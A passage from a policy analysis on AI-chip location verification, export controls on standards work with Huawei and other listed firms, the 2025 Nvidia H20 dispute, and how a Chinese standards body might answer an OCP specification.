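Several Chinese companies that OCP would want in a discussion of AI chips are on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organizations that generally need a license to receive American technology. Commerce added Huawei and Sugon in 2019, and Inspur, Biren and Moore Threads in 2023.

As soon as Huawei was listed, an American engineer who explained an unpublished idea in a standards meeting with Huawei staff might have been making an illegal export, so some American companies limited their participation. In June 2020 Commerce let companies release certain technology to Huawei for standards work without a license. The permission applied only to groups that met the definition of a consensus standards body in Circular A-119, and OCP probably does not.

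A September 2022 rule extended the permission to every organization on the list and based it on the activity, so the type of standards body mattered less. The permission covered less sensitive technology and software, plus some encryption technology. Published information is outside the export rules, so Huawei can download an approved OCP specification like anyone else.

An Nvidia engineer could therefore probably discuss the format of a landmark's challenge, or the signature method for the reply, with a Huawei engineer. She would probably still need a license to share an unpublished circuit design showing how an advanced AI chip protects its private key. This limit is awkward because the other side would most want to examine the key's security. Drafting privately under a nondisclosure agreement would also carry more legal risk than an open meeting.

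A cautious legal department could tell engineers to avoid any meeting with a listed company, even where export controls allow the conversation. The *Charter of the Technology Consortium Council* (2025), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), states that export controls have "complicated the operations of standards developers" and are expected to keep doing so.

### The H20 dispute

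On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within American export limits for China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also cited claims by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It asked Nvidia to explain the alleged risks and provide documents.

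Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. The regulator's announcement contained no technical evidence that the H20 had either function. Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese authorities had nevertheless urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work.

Other actions by American officials made the accusation easier to believe. Congress was already considering the Chip Security Act, and Reuters reported in August that officials had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers they thought might be diverted to China. Those were separate devices hidden in the packaging or the server, so they weren't evidence about the H20, but that distinction might not reassure a Chinese buyer.

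Nvidia faced this pressure over a function it said did not exist, so a chip with a published OCP location check would probably face more. In 2023 the same regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from Micron, an American company, after a security review. The regulator could treat the location check as grounds for a similar ban. A Chinese cloud company might refuse the chip even before a ban, to avoid having to replace thousands of chips later.

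A public specification would address part of the complaint by letting Chinese engineers confirm that the check could not shut the chip down. The basic problem is that an American agency would still receive the answers.

Nvidia could sell a version of its chips with the location check permanently switched off. If the sale to China was legal, this would do little harm to export enforcement, because the American government would already know where the chips had gone. A smuggler also could not easily use such a chip to send false replies to a landmark elsewhere, because the chip could not sign them. But this version would remove Chinese data centers from any wider system for tracking AI computing.

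China's government does not object to monitoring computing as such. In February 2026 the industry ministry announced regional platforms that would register identifiers for computing resources, schedule their use and monitor their operation, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】工信部：建設國家算力互聯互通節點，構建國家算力體系* (2026). UDN's *陸加快6G、衛星通信等技術攻關 將制定算力市場化定價標準* (2026) reports that the ministry promised in July to strengthen this monitoring and issue a guide to computing standards. The announced purpose is to use computing power more efficiently, and the platforms, as reported, involve no function inside the chip. Still, these plans suggest that Beijing objects to an American tracking system mainly because of who controls it.

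### Three possible responses from ODCC

The responses differ in which chips they leave out and who can check the rest. The table covers a scenario in which OCP has published a location check and American-designed chips sold outside China use it.

| ODCC's response | Chips left uncovered | What the United States could verify | What China could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the feature | Chinese chips, and American chips in China with the check switched off | Approximate locations of participating American chips | Nothing new |
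| Writes a rival feature | Older chips, and chips that owners never register | The same American chips, but no Chinese ones | Registered chips in China, including foreign ones if Beijing requires it |
| Adopts a matching feature under an agreement | Older and undeclared chips, and chips in countries outside the agreement | Declared chips in China | Declared chips in the United States |

**ODCC ignores the feature.** This is the most likely result for now, because ODCC's members have no commercial reason to build a location check. The number of uncovered chips would be large. UDN's *華為昇騰950超節點首次真機亮相WAIC 384超節點已商用超750套* (2026) reports that Huawei has put more than 750 of its Ascend 384 supernodes into commercial use. If each has 384 chips, that is

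750 × 384 = 288,000 chips

Huawei has also shown a newer system that connects 1,024 chips, and China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes a Sugon cluster built for 100,000. A single Huawei chip cannot easily compete with Nvidia's best, but Huawei partly compensates by linking many of them. A count of the world's AI computing that left out these machines would be far too low.

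The United States could still look for large data centers from outside. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared ones by their heat, and that electricity use roughly indicates how much computing they do. Neither method can distinguish training an AI model from running a climate simulation of similar size.

However, ODCC's refusal would do limited damage to export enforcement. Finding smuggled American chips doesn't require tracking Huawei chips, and a chip diverted from Malaysia would fail its location check whether or not ODCC had a similar rule.

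ODCC could write a rival feature that puts an identity key in each chip and has the chip report to the industry ministry's platforms. Chinese regulators would then know where Huawei's chips were and perhaps who was using them. American officials would get this information only if Beijing chose to share it.

The registry might list smuggled Nvidia chips, because a Chinese data center might have to register them to sell computing through a regional platform. The Chinese government could then have a better list of smuggled American chips than the US government has, and it would have no reason to share it.

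Chipmakers that sold in both markets would face two sets of requirements. They could sell different versions in different countries, as PC makers did because of China's alternative to the Trusted Platform Module. A single chip that contained both functions would be harder to secure, and each government would distrust the function the other required. Nvidia might reasonably decide that the Chinese market was not worth the trouble.

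**ODCC adopts a matching feature.** The two governments would first agree on something they both wanted to check, such as a limit on the size of AI training runs. OCP and ODCC would then publish specifications that used the same messages, so that one landmark could query either side's chips. The specifications could allow different signature methods, so Chinese chips could keep using Chinese cryptography.

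The agreement would need a more precise location check than export control does. An export-control agency only has to rule out forbidden places. A treaty partner has to confirm that a chip is in a declared data center. Suppose Huawei's chips were in Guiyang, a center for data storage in southwestern China, and American officials wanted to know that they were within 100 kilometers of the declared site. With a landmark at the site and a reply over fiber, the longest acceptable round trip would be

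(2 × 100 km) ÷ (200 km/ms) = 1 ms

A landmark in Seoul would be useless for this because it is more than 2,000 kilometers from Guiyang. The landmark would have to be in China and trusted by both governments. Even one millisecond of unexplained signing time would double the possible distance, so the chip would also need the fast reply described earlier for Caliptra.

China would expect the same access in return. Landmarks acceptable to Beijing would have to query chips in Virginia or Texas, and American hyperscalers would have to respond to the queries. The June text of the Chip Security Act exempts chips inside the United States, so this kind of agreement would need another law.

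The United States would also have less reason to trust the chipmaker when checking a Huawei chip in Guiyang than when tracking an Nvidia chip in Malaysia. Nvidia is under American law, but Huawei is under Chinese law, and the Chinese government might be the one cheating. Huawei could keep copies of the private keys and use a decoy at the declared site to answer for chips that were somewhere else. China would have the same worry about Nvidia.

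A matching specification cannot solve this. For an agreement between the United States and China, Scher and Thiergart rely heavily on physical access. Inspectors could start by counting the chips in each data center and installing cameras to check that none are removed. On-chip checks would later reduce the access inspectors need, provided that both sides had secured the supply chain so that chips left the factory with the right mechanism. Someone would also have to monitor the factories for undeclared chips.

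Scher and Thiergart warn that small data centers, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, could carry out a large training run together. An agreement that covered only the biggest Chinese and American clusters would therefore leave an obvious loophole.

### Do separate committees defeat a common requirement?

A pessimist would say two committees can always undercut each other. If OCP's specification makes American chips less attractive, a cloud company in the Gulf could instead buy Huawei systems with no location check. OCP's members would lose sales and press for a weaker specification. The Chip Security Act's foreign-competition waiver exists partly because Congress took this possibility seriously.

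The argument is reasonable, but it depends on Huawei having enough chips to export and on buyers being willing to use them. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export rules, which gives companies with American business a reason to hesitate. For now, many buyers outside China would probably accept a modest location check to get Nvidia's chips, but they might not accept one that also reported their computing use.

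The optimistic view is that technical groups can prepare for an agreement before governments are ready to sign one. A small precedent is the 2017 alliance between ODCC and DMTF, an American-based group that writes standards for managing computers. ODCC wanted its server and network specifications to align with Redfish, DMTF's standard for controlling servers remotely. Under the plan in DMTF (2017), ODCC could join DMTF's working groups without voting rights and comment on drafts, and DMTF would review ODCC's documents. DMTF announced the alliance that July as a way to keep the two sets of standards "coordinated and aligned".

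OCP and ODCC could copy this arrangement without merging or giving each other a vote. They could also meet in a more neutral forum, such as IEEE's *Open Data Center Initiative*, which hosts discussion of data-center technology worldwide. It is open to companies, universities and government agencies, according to the *IC24-016 Open Data Center Interest form*. The initiative's chair, Liang Guo, has the same name as a CAICT employee who led an ODCC working group in 2019.

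Redfish was an easier subject because a data-center operator benefits when one program can manage servers from several makers. A governance feature has no comparable commercial reward, so engineers at Alibaba or Google are unlikely to spend years on it unless their governments ask them to.

Early work could still save time. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering, are the least developed. If two governments agreed to limit training runs after a serious accident, they would have to rely on whatever mechanisms were already in their chips. With little effort, OCP could publish the message format separately from any list of approved landmarks and let each chipmaker choose its signature method. ODCC could then adopt the format without accepting an American agency as the verifier.
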